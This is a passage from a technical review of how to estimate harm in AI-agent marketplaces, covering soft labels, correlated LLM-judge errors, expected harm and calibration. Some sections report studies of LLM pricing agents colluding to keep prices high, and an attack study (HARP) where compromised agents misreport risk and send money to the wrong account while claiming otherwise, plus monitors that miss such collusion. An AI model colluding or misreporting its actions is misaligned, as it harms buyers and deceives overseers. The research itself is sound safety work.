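where *m* is the number of rules and the factor *fᵢ* is β*ᵢ*α*ᵢ* if rule *i* votes correctly, β*ᵢ*(1 − α*ᵢ*) if it votes incorrectly and 1 − β*ᵢ* if it abstains. Nobody knows which votes are correct, so the method adds up the probabilities for both possible truths and looks for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most likely. Ratner and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model when the rules are independent.

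An abstention has the same factor whether the interaction was harmful or not, so it cancels out and leaves the odds unchanged. If one rule that is right 80% of the time votes "harmful" and all the others abstain, the harm probability is 0.8, however many others there are. In SWARM, by contrast, every check that finds nothing pushes *p* upwards. Which treatment is better depends on whether the check would have noticed a problem. A verifier that tests every figure in a report provides evidence when it finds no errors, but a planner that can't recognise a bad legal summary provides almost no evidence when it raises no objection.

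The soft labels can then train an ordinary classifier on other features of the interactions, with each case counting partly as harmful and partly as harmless. The classifier can also score interactions on which every rule abstained. On tasks such as extracting links between genes and diseases from scientific papers, Ratner and colleagues' method scored an average of 2.34 points higher than an earlier way of labelling data automatically, measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a working system. In its user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than by labelling by hand, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than that of models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

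These are good results, but the tasks had answers that an expert could look up, so the researchers could tell whether the rules worked. Ratner and colleagues also prove that errors shrink as unlabelled data accumulate, at the same rate as with labelled data, but the proof makes the demanding assumption that the model correctly describes how the rules make mistakes. They expect users to write rules that overlap, and they let users declare that two rules are similar or that one corrects another.

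SWARM's signals would often overlap. If the planner asks for rework because the verifier rejected the summary, one event produces two penalties. Together they lower the example summary's score from 0.78 to 0.38, and *p* from 0.83 to 0.68. A method that learns from agreement between signals can make much larger errors, because it would treat the agreement as evidence that both signals are accurate.

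### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models are the most natural raters for a marketplace. An operator could ask several of them whether each hire was harmful and feed the answers into the Dawid–Skene formula. However, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests panels of models on financial reports, notes that the Dawid–Skene method and two well-known extensions assume that raters make independent errors, and that models that share training data violate this assumption.

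*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far models' errors are from being independent. Nine models from seven developers were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together.

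A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 for Kohli's panel. Adding more judges would barely help, because at this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. If a panel judging harm behaved this way, about 9,100 of every 100,000 hires it unanimously cleared would be mistakes, while an operator who assumed independence would expect about 20.

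Contested questions, where a defensible minority answer counts as an error, may explain some of this, but they can't be the main cause. The effective number was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers about which of two chatbot responses is better.

Using stronger models as judges may not make their errors more independent. Kohli cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on some benchmarks models agree on wrong answers 60% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges made from five small open models with a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three large models were far more accurate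 on a newer version of RewardBench, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of responses that people compared for safety, are closer to the marketplace's problem. The large models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 on this dataset. Their average accuracy was 71%, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 68%. With 300 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that voting helped.

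The correlation among the large models could partly come from wrong reference answers. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong and three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of items. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because they would all be marked wrong on the same bad items. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong answers at random hardly changed the correlation among the small judges, but those judges were already wrong on more than a third of items, so the result is weak evidence about judges that are rarely wrong. The concern is real. Kohli avoided the newer RewardBench because language models had supplied some of its reference answers. The correlation of 0.56 may therefore be too high, though the small models' results and Kohli's are much harder to explain this way.

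### Why agreement then misleads

The three-rater calculation shows how correlated errors affect a label model. Suppose A is still 90% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, while B and C are each 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. A now agrees with each of the others on 66% of messages. B and C agree with each other on 82%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent.

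The agreements are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.63 on the scale where 0 is chance. The formula gives A an accuracy of 70% and B and C an accuracy of 90%, which is the reverse of the truth. B and C look reliable because they often agree, even when both are wrong, and A looks unreliable because it disagrees with them in those cases.

The error in the soft label is even larger. When A labels a message harmful, B and C label it harmless, and half of all messages are again harmful, the correct harm probability is about 75%, because A is usually right and B and C together provide little more evidence than either alone. The label model gives 3%, so an operator relying on it would confidently deliver the message. Collecting more messages would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

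The operator would have no warning, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly. Walter and Irwig noted in 1988 that correlated errors make observers look more accurate than they are and can make a competent observer look like the careless one. They said this might explain their own radiology results, if the first and third readers shared mistakes. Four or more raters provide enough information to test the independence assumption, but they warned that the test may have little power to detect a violation.

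The damage in Kohli's experiment was milder because all nine models had similar accuracy, so there wasn't one good judge facing a bloc of bad ones. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% there, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. It did slightly better than the majority on one of the other three tests and about the same on the remaining two. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy barely helped either. Kohli concludes that the judges limit accuracy, not the method of combining them.

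Choosing judges that fail differently helps more, but only up to a point. Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six large ones and raised the effective number on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Adding worse judges can make a panel more independent. Choosing models from different companies isn't reliable either, since in both studies they shared errors nearly as often as models from the same company.

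Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a small set of trusted examples to measure each rater's accuracy and find the mistakes that raters share. For raters A, B and C, 100 messages with known outcomes would give each accuracy to within about 9 percentage points, enough to show that A is the good one. But if 5% of messages are harmful, a random 100 would contain only about five harmful ones, too few to measure how often each rater misses harm. The operator would need either a much larger sample or one that deliberately includes more of the messages on which the raters disagree. Adding disagreements would not capture the cases where all three are wrong together, so the operator would also need to check some messages that every rater cleared.

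## From probabilities to expected harm across a population

*Expected harm* is the probability that an interaction was harmful multiplied by the size of the harm if it was. The marketplace operator can't judge how bad a wrong summary would be from the probability alone, because it could cost a client $50 or $5 million. A hire with a harm probability of 0.27 and a possible loss of $1,000 has an expected harm of $270. No client loses exactly $270, but if the probabilities are calibrated, the average loss over thousands of such hires will be close to that figure.

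### The value of one interaction

SWARM separates what an interaction does to the two agents from what it does to everyone else. The two agents together gain an amount *s*⁺ from a beneficial interaction and lose *s*⁻ from a harmful one. Everyone else loses *h* from a harmful interaction and nothing from a beneficial one. Aiersilan and Savitt weight these amounts by the soft label:

expected surplus = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻

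expected harm = (1 − *p*) × *h*

In four of the seven scenarios, *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and *h* is 2, in arbitrary units. For the contract summary that the planner sent back once, *p* = 0.73, so the expected surplus is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.19 and the expected harm is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54.

With these values, the two agents expect to profit from any interaction with *p* above 1/3. Counting the loss to everyone else, an interaction is worth having only if *p* is above 0.6. At *p* = 0.5, the agents expect to gain 0.5 and everyone else expects to lose 1, so the agents would go ahead with an interaction that is expected to do more harm than good.

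Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*, and a common remedy is to charge it to whoever causes it. In SWARM, the setting ρ is the share of the expected harm charged to each agent. Aiersilan and Savitt describe ρ = 1 as full internalization, but their equations charge the two agents separately. If both have ρ = 1, the harm is charged twice and their break-even point rises to *p* = 0.71, which would deter them from some worthwhile deals. The two shares would have to add up to 1 for the harm to be charged only once.

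The experimenters choose *h* and use the same value for every harmful interaction in a scenario. A real operator would have to estimate *h* for each job, perhaps from the value of the contract or from past claims. A wrong estimate of *h* distorts expected harm as much as a wrong probability does.

### Five measures and what they share

Suppose agents propose five hires, with *p* = 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and accept the first three. The average *p* is 0.70 for accepted hires, 0.45 for rejected hires and 0.60 for all five.

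The toxicity rate and the quality gap can be calculated from these averages. SWARM's *spread* is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the average *p* of all proposals, multiplied by *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ to convert the difference in probability into a difference in payoff. The *conditional loss* is the initiating agent's average payoff from accepted interactions minus its average payoff over all proposals. Despite the name, a positive value means selection helped the agent. The table assumes that *s*⁺ is 2 and *s*⁻ is 1, and that the initiating agent receives half the surplus and pays no fees or charges for harm.

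| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surplus per accepted hire | 0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 1 | 1.10 |
| Toxicity rate | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 | 0.30 |
| Quality gap | 0.70 − 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Spread | 3 × (0.70 − 0.60) | 0.30 |
| Conditional loss | 0.55 − 0.40 | 0.15 |

An operator could take the positive gap, spread and conditional loss as three signs that agents are choosing well. They are one sign. The average over all proposals is a weighted average of the accepted and rejected ones:

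average of all = acceptance rate × average accepted + rejection rate × average rejected

Subtracting this from the accepted average leaves the rejection rate times the quality gap. Therefore

spread = (*s*⁺ + *s*⁻) × rejection rate × quality gap

which here is 3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.30. The spread always has the same sign as the gap. The conditional loss is half the spread in this example because the initiating agent gets half the surplus. It contains separate information only when fees, transfers or reputation differ between accepted and rejected interactions. Expected surplus adds nothing to the toxicity rate either, since with these values it equals 2 − 3 × the toxicity rate.

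The spread is also hard to compare between scenarios. In SWARM's collusion scenario, *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ add up to 4.5, so the same five hires would have a spread of 0.45 even though the agents chose no better.

The toxicity rate and the quality gap measure different things. If accepted hires had an average *p* of 0.30 and rejected ones 0.05, the gap would still be 0.25, but the toxicity rate would be 0.70. The agents would be good at avoiding the worst offers, but even the offers they accepted would probably be harmful.

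### Severity, dependence and volume

Many small harms and one rare disaster can have the same expected value. Suppose one marketplace has 1,000 hires, each with a 10% chance of losing a client $100. Another has 999 hires that carry no risk and one with a 1% chance of losing a client $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000 in both. If the small losses are independent, an operator with $50,000 in reserve can almost certainly cover them. In the second marketplace, the same operator has a 1% chance of going bankrupt.

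The toxicity rate is even less useful here, because it is 0.1 in the marketplace with small losses and 0.00001 in the one that could ruin its operator. An operator who is concerned about disasters therefore needs a separate measure, such as the probability that total losses exceed the reserve.

That probability also depends on whether failures happen together. If 1,000 hires each have a 1% probability of being harmful, the expected number of harmful hires is 10, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the operator will usually see between 4 and 16 harmful hires. But if all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update breaks them all, the number of harmful hires is either 0 or 1,000, and the standard deviation is about 100.

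An operator who judged these marketplaces by their history would probably prefer the one with the shared model, which would be a mistake. That marketplace has no harmful hires 99% of the time, while the one with independent failures has about ten every time.

Even partial dependence between failures can greatly increase the standard deviation. If each pair of failures has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999*r*) times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of 0.05 raises it from about 3 to 22. A correlation of 0.39, the average between errors in Kohli's panel of nine models, would raise it to 62. The soft labels would be identical in all these cases, because each describes a single interaction. To estimate the joint risk, the operator also has to record what the hires have in common, such as the model, the supplier and the source of the data.

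The toxicity rate can also fall while total harm rises. If accepted hires double from 1,000 to 2,000 and the rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the expected number of harmful hires rises from 300 to 400. This can happen when the original 1,000 hires are as harmful as before and the 1,000 new ones have an average harm probability of 0.10. A regulator assessing how much damage the marketplace does would want the total, while a client choosing a marketplace would want the rate.

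A total still doesn't show who bears the harm. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. They argue that we judge such a policy differently if the 1,000 all come from one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, than if they are chosen at random. They suggest adding a penalty to the total when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set amount. An operator can make a simpler check with soft labels by averaging the harm probability separately for each kind of client. This might show that most of the expected harm falls on clients whose contracts are in Portuguese.

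Beckers and colleagues also consider replacing each probability with a weight that reflects how people react to risk. In one of their examples, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. Minimizing expected harm favors the slower speed, but most people prefer the faster one. Giving tiny probabilities a weight of zero reproduces that preference.

This is useful as a description of people, but it would be a bad rule for a marketplace. An operator who rounded a 1% risk down to zero would remove the million-dollar disaster from the total. Giving small probabilities too much weight can also be dangerous. Gigerenzer, cited by Beckers and colleagues, found that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that deaths rose significantly as a result. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide how far a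 measure of harm should follow people's reactions.

### Harm to people outside the interaction

SWARM's expected harm is meant to include harm to outsiders, but the probability in its formula comes from the two participants' signals. If two agents cooperate to keep prices high, for example, their signals can look good even though buyers are harmed.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, each agent chose a price and then learned both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. The agents had no other way to communicate. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Even so, GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive benchmark, the level at which neither firm could gain by changing only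 its own price.

Concern about price wars was part of the reason. Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing this concern, and reran the simulations. Prices in the reruns were significantly higher.

The effect depends on the model and its instructions. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, running each of two prompts 21 times. Prices exceeded the benchmark in 76% of runs with the prompt that stressed protecting profitability, and in 29% with the one that mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. The effect also depends on the number of sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices about 22% above the benchmark with two patient agents (ones that value future profits), 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion of this kind is therefore mainly a concern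 in markets with few sellers.

Suppose a purchasing agent pays one of two such sellers $122 for data that would cost $100 under competition. The seller delivers the data and the buyer doesn't complain, so the signals could match those of the wrong summary that the planner accepted, which had *p* = 0.85. With *h* = 2, the expected harm is 0.30. A sale at $100 with the same signals has the same *p* and expected harm because the formula doesn't include price, so a market of colluding sellers would have the same toxicity rate as a competitive one.

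The buyer is a participant here and could reveal the harm by complaining, but a buyer who sees two similar prices has no reason to complain. If the operator labels dealings between the sellers instead, the overcharged buyers are outsiders and both participants benefit. Fish and colleagues' experiments had no such dealings to label, because the sellers only watched each other's prices. SWARM's collusion detector monitors how often pairs of agents interact, so it would probably miss these sellers too.

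More accurate signals from the participants wouldn't solve this, because SWARM's formula assigns outsiders a loss only when the interaction itself is harmful, and price-fixing benefits the sellers by taking money from other people. The operator needs a separate probability of harm to outsiders, based on its own evidence, such as prices in similar markets with more sellers. Other agents could profit this way too. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, and consumers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had no explicit agreement.

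The size of the harm needs to vary as well. Garra tested a charge based on a model by the economist Harrington, in which fixed fines don't change a cartel's long-run price but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Under the profit-protecting prompt, this charge brought prices close to the competitive benchmark, while a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the benchmark. SWARM's *h* works more like a fixed fine because it is the same at $122 as at $100, so charging the seller for expected harm gives it no reason to lower the price. However, a real operator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the simulation's demand formula.

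### Harm compared with what?

If the data is worth $150 to the buyer who paid $122, the buyer gained $28. That is better than no purchase, but worse than the $50 gain a competitive price would have given. Whether the sale did harm depends on which comparison the operator uses.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make the comparison explicit by giving each person a *default*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than an alternative action would have produced. *Quantifying Harm* turns this into an amount:

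harm = the lower of the default and the alternative outcome, minus the actual outcome

If the result is negative, the harm is zero. When there are several alternatives, the definition takes the one that gives the largest harm.

With a default of $0 (no worse off than without the purchase), the buyer is not harmed. With a default of $50, the harm is $22 if the seller could have charged the competitive price. If the lowest price the seller could have offered was $110, the buyer's best alternative was a gain of $40, and the harm is $12. An auditor would label the same sale beneficial under the $0 default and harmful under the $50 one. The operator therefore has to choose the default before anyone checks the labels, or two careful auditors could disagree about every sale.

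Changing the default can also reverse a decision, even if the probabilities and outcomes stay the same. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is better. If the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so medication is better.

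Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it makes clear what people are arguing about. They describe a patient who dies after an AI system misses an operable tumor. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a human doctor, who would probably have found the tumor. The hospital compares it with the results of its policy of using a system that is more accurate than doctors overall. A client who receives a bad summary could have the same dispute with a marketplace whose summaries are good on average.

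*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default outcome. The difference matters when comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 80% survive. If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have survived without treatment but die from it. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other, and get 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2.

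Both approaches have a weakness. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody counts as harming nobody. *Counterfactual harm* argues that using a default outcome produces false positives, because an action can cause an outcome worse than the default without being what we would call harmful.

The objection to doing nothing as the default seems more serious for a marketplace. SWARM's toxicity rate covers only accepted interactions, so an operator who blocked nearly every hire could have a very low rate while clients went without work they needed. Another measure, such as the surplus, has to include the loss from blocking.

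All these definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The 10% figure for Treatment 2 assumes that its effects are unrelated to who would have survived untreated. With the same survival rates, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how many of the patients it kills would have died anyway. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines expected harm relative to a baseline decision by averaging only the losses, so that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. The paper shows that an AI system's observed behavior determines only a range for how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause.

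An audit of the marketplace has a similar limit. Comparing clients who hired an agent with similar clients who didn't could show that hiring helps on average, but not how many clients it made worse off.

Simple comparisons can also miss harm when agents are interchangeable. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The drone harmed the refugees even though they would have died anyway. Similarly, an agent that leaks a client's files has done harm even if another agent would have leaked them an hour later. Their definition handles such cases by holding some actual facts fixed, in this case that the other agent did not leak the files. This matters in a large population of agents, where another agent is often ready to do the same thing.

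### Comparing an attacked system with a clean run

Researchers can observe the alternative if they control the whole system and can run the same task twice. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) did this to measure how harm spreads from one agent to others. They built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud, compliance and customer service. A router passes work between them, and a decision engine approves or rejects requests. The researchers ran each request normally, reset the database, and ran it again with an attack.

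In one attacked run, a customer asked to send $3,875 to account A049. The risk agent found a medium risk rating but reported it as low, and the compliance agent changed an expiry date. The customer service agent then sent the money to account A102 and reported that it had gone to A049. Nobody rejected the work or asked for it again, so a label computed from the participants' signals would probably have been favorable.

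Rahman and colleagues score harm by comparing each agent's output in the attacked run with its output in the clean run. One score comes from rules that check for changes in numbers, wording, account names, approval decisions and blocked requests. Two more come from AI judges, which the paper doesn't name. An agent's harm is the average of the three scores. The *local harm* is the total harm for the agents that the researchers attacked, the *global harm* is the total for all participating agents, and the *harm amplification* is global harm divided by local harm.

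The main experiment covers four kinds of attack, with three scenarios each. A scenario normally has 100 requests, half of which trigger the attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. Without any defense, the averages were:

| Attack | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several colluding agents | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
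| Corrupted shared information | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

Rahman and colleagues correctly conclude that a single compromised agent produces the strongest amplification, measured as the ratio of global to local harm, but this attack also had the lowest global harm. Its ratio is high partly because of how the ratio is calculated. Global harm includes the attacked agents, so the ratio is 1 when nothing spreads, and it tends to fall as the researchers attack more agents. If six agents all deviated equally, the ratio would be 6 with one attacked agent and 2 with three. Subtracting local from global harm measures the spread more fairly, and gives 0.65 for the single compromised agent and between 0.34 and 0.44 for the other attacks. By this measure, the single agent's errors still spread the most, but less than twice as much as those from the other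 attacks, whereas the ratios differ by a factor of about 2.5.

The amplification ratio can also improve when total harm does not. In a scenario where a compromised financial analyst inflates stock prices, Rahman and colleagues tested a defense called IntegrityGuard. It checks an agent's finished work against its assigned task and its tool results, and replaces suspicious work with a blocking message. Amplification fell from 3.44 to 1.52, but global harm stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell because harm outside the attacked agent dropped from 0.39 to 0.19 while harm at that agent rose from 0.16 to 0.36.

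The defense reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 44% to 6%. The harm score probably doesn't reflect this improvement because HARP counts a blocked request as a deviation from the clean run, so stopping an attack adds to the score. On a separate measure, the system handled only 78% of ordinary requests correctly with the defense, compared with 100% without it.

The two judges' scores differ more in the amount of harm than in its spread. For a single compromised agent without a defense, average global harm was 0.56 from one judge, 0.97 from the other and 1.09 from the rules. Dividing each by the same scorer's local harm gives ratios of 3.5, 4.2 and 4.0. The finding that harm spreads therefore doesn't depend on one scorer, although all three compare the same pairs of runs and could share mistakes. If the model's wording varies from run to run, some of the deviation would appear without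 an attack, and comparing two clean runs of each request would show how much.

The amount of deviation, even if measured perfectly, is not the amount of harm. The rule that checks account names gives the same score whether the customer loses $3,875 or $3.8 million, and a harmless change in wording also adds to the total. The clean run is a poor baseline if the system does harm without being attacked. Two pricing agents that keep prices high even when nobody attacks them would overcharge customers in both runs, so the comparison would show no harm.

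## When the probabilities can be trusted

A harm probability is *calibrated* if, among interactions assigned a probability *x*, a share *x* are harmful. SWARM computes its toxicity rate, quality gap and expected harm from *p*, so an operator can read them as measures of harm only if 1 − *p* is calibrated.

### Comparing labels with outcomes

Suppose lawyers check 1,000 of the marketplace's hires, picked at random. The operator had given each one a harm probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7.

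| Harm probability | Hires | Harmful hires expected | Harmful hires found | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 90 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 280 | 0.28 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the shares in the last column against the labels. Calibrated labels fall on the diagonal. Here the share rises only from 0.20 to 0.45 while the label rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so the line is too flat. This is the usual sign of overconfidence, meaning the labels are closer to 0 and 1 than the evidence justifies.

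The expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of hires, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10. The expected total is still correct because the labels predict 50 harmful hires too few in the top row and 50 too many in the 0.7 row. These errors cancel only while the mix of hires stays the same. If buyers turn down everything labelled 0.7, the toxicity rate of the other 800 hires is 140/800 = 0.175, but their true harm rate is 190/800 ≈ 0.24.

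Another measure, the *Brier score*, dates from 1950, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). It is the average squared difference between the label and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a harmful hire and 0 for a harmless one. For a label of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.09 if the hire is harmful and 0.49 if it is harmless. Lower scores are better, and the score for the table is 0.210.

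Labelling every hire 0.28, the overall share, would score 0.202 and have no calibration error, but it would not help buyers choose between hires. Replacing each label with the share that the lawyers found lowers the score to 0.193. The signals are therefore informative about harm, but the original labels are so exaggerated that a constant label scores better.

### Fitting a correction

The operator can use the lawyers' results to correct the labels. The best-known method is *temperature scaling*, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended for neural networks as the simplest fix and often the most effective. It converts each probability *q* to its log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), divides by a constant *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. The operator picks the *T* that makes the known outcomes most likely. A *T* above 1 pulls every label towards 0.5.

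Temperature scaling can improve the usual error measure, calibration error, and still make the population total less accurate. For the 1,000 hires, the best *T* is about 1.7, which changes the labels 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.21, 0.37 and 0.63. The calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0.06, but the expected number of harmful hires rises from 280, which was correct, to about 342. Only 45% of the hires labelled 0.7 were harmful, but temperature scaling can't lower that label to 0.45 because it can't move a label across 0.5.

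*Platt scaling* fits two numbers instead of one:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

With *a* = 0.39 and *b* = −0.53, the labels become 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, which match the lawyers' findings. Fitting the added constant *b* makes the average label equal the share of harmful cases in the checked sample, which matters when the labels are used to estimate a total.

*Isotonic regression* drops the formula and fits a step function to the outcomes, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower harm probability. Here it would replace each label with the observed share of harmful hires at that label. If the hires labelled 0.3 had turned out harmful less often than those labelled 0.1, it would have merged the two groups and given them the same probability. Because the method is so flexible, it will fit chance variation when there are only a few dozen cases.

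Temperature scaling consists of fitting a constant to outcomes. SWARM's formula looks similar, but its constant, *k* = 2, is a default that nobody fitted. Aiersilan and Savitt describe *k* as an inverse temperature and call the curve a "calibrated sigmoid", as does the SWARM project page. They more accurately call the mapping "uncalibrated" in their list of limitations.

Suppose beneficial and harmful interactions are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same variance σ². Leznik shows that SWARM's formula then gives exactly the right probability of benefit if *k* = 2μ/σ². So *k* = 2 is right under these assumptions when μ = σ².

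If the centres are 0.5 and −0.5, *k* = 2 is correct when the standard deviation is 0.71. A bell curve that wide would put about a quarter of beneficial interactions above 1, the highest score SWARM allows. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the correct *k* is about 11, and a score of 0.2 means *p* = 0.90 instead of the 0.60 given by *k* = 2.

The assumption that harmful and harmless interactions are equally common matters as much. SWARM gives *p* = 0.5 to a score of 0, which is right in Leznik's setting only if half of all interactions are harmful. If 5% are, the formula needs an added constant of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and a score of 0 should give *p* = 0.95. SWARM has no such constant, and no choice of *k* can correct this.

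### When buyers know more than the label

Even perfectly calibrated labels can give the wrong toxicity rate, because the rate covers only the interactions that agents accept. Two averages over the accepted interactions need to be equal:

true harm rate = average of P(harm | *p*, accepted)

toxicity rate = average of 1 − *p*

Calibration over all proposals means that P(harm | *p*) = 1 − *p*. If agents decide using *p* alone, perhaps with some randomness, then once *p* is known, their acceptance of a proposal gives no further information about harm. P(harm | *p*, accepted) is therefore also 1 − *p*, and the two averages are equal. This holds for any such rule, including a strict cut-off.

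The argument fails when agents use other information. Suppose there are 1,000 proposals with *p* = 0.6, half from sellers with a good reputation and half from sellers without one. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second are harmful, 400 proposals are harmful in total, so the label is calibrated. Buyers who accept proposals only from reputable sellers have a toxicity rate of 0.40 and a true harm rate of 0.20. If they choose the other sellers because they are cheaper, the toxicity rate is still 0.40 but the true harm rate is 0.60. The quality gap is zero in both cases, although the buyers chose well in the first and badly in the second.

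SWARM itself contains agents of this kind. Aiersilan and Savitt's cautious agents deal only with partners with an unblemished history, so their decisions depend on more than the *p* of the current proposal.

In a real marketplace, rework and verifier rejections happen after a buyer has hired an agent, so the buyer can't have used a *p* that depends on them. The practical solution is to calibrate the labels on a checked sample of accepted hires. The two averages then agree, apart from sampling error, until buyers change how they choose. This doesn't fix the quality gap, because a hire that never took place has no rework to count and no outcome to check.

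### When harm is rarer

Labels calibrated in one population can be badly wrong in another where the *prevalence*, the true share of harmful cases, is different. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) gives the example that the same symptoms are much more likely to mean flu during flu season.

A harm probability of 0.5 that is calibrated in a marketplace where 20% of hires are harmful is too high for the same signals in a marketplace where 2% are. In the first marketplace, the odds of harm before anyone looks at the signals are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the signals must have multiplied the odds by 4. In the second, the odds start at 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, and the same signals raise them to 0.082, a probability of 0.075. An operator who kept the 0.5 label would expect 500 harmful hires among 1,000 with these signals and would find about 75.

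The calculation assumes that harmful hires produce the same signals in both marketplaces, and that harmless hires do too. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) uses the standard name for this situation, *label shift*. The assumption could easily fail. For example, if the second marketplace has less harm because it expelled its clumsiest agents, the remaining harmful hires may look much more like harmless ones.

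When the assumption holds, the correction subtracts the same amount from every label's log-odds, about 2.5 in this example. It doesn't fix labels that were already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the adjustment, although its effect on the probability may grow or shrink.

An operator who doesn't know the new prevalence can estimate it without new outcomes, using a method that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. The method starts with the old prevalence as its estimate, corrects every label to match the current estimate, takes the average corrected label as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Alexandari and colleagues point out that this works only if the labels were calibrated in the first population, which is not true of labels from modern neural networks. They found the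 method hard to beat once they had suitably calibrated the networks.

Safety benchmarks make this problem very common, because their designers often include about as many harmful items as harmless ones. A harm probability of 0.9 calibrated on such a benchmark corresponds to 0.16 in a marketplace where 2% of hires are harmful.

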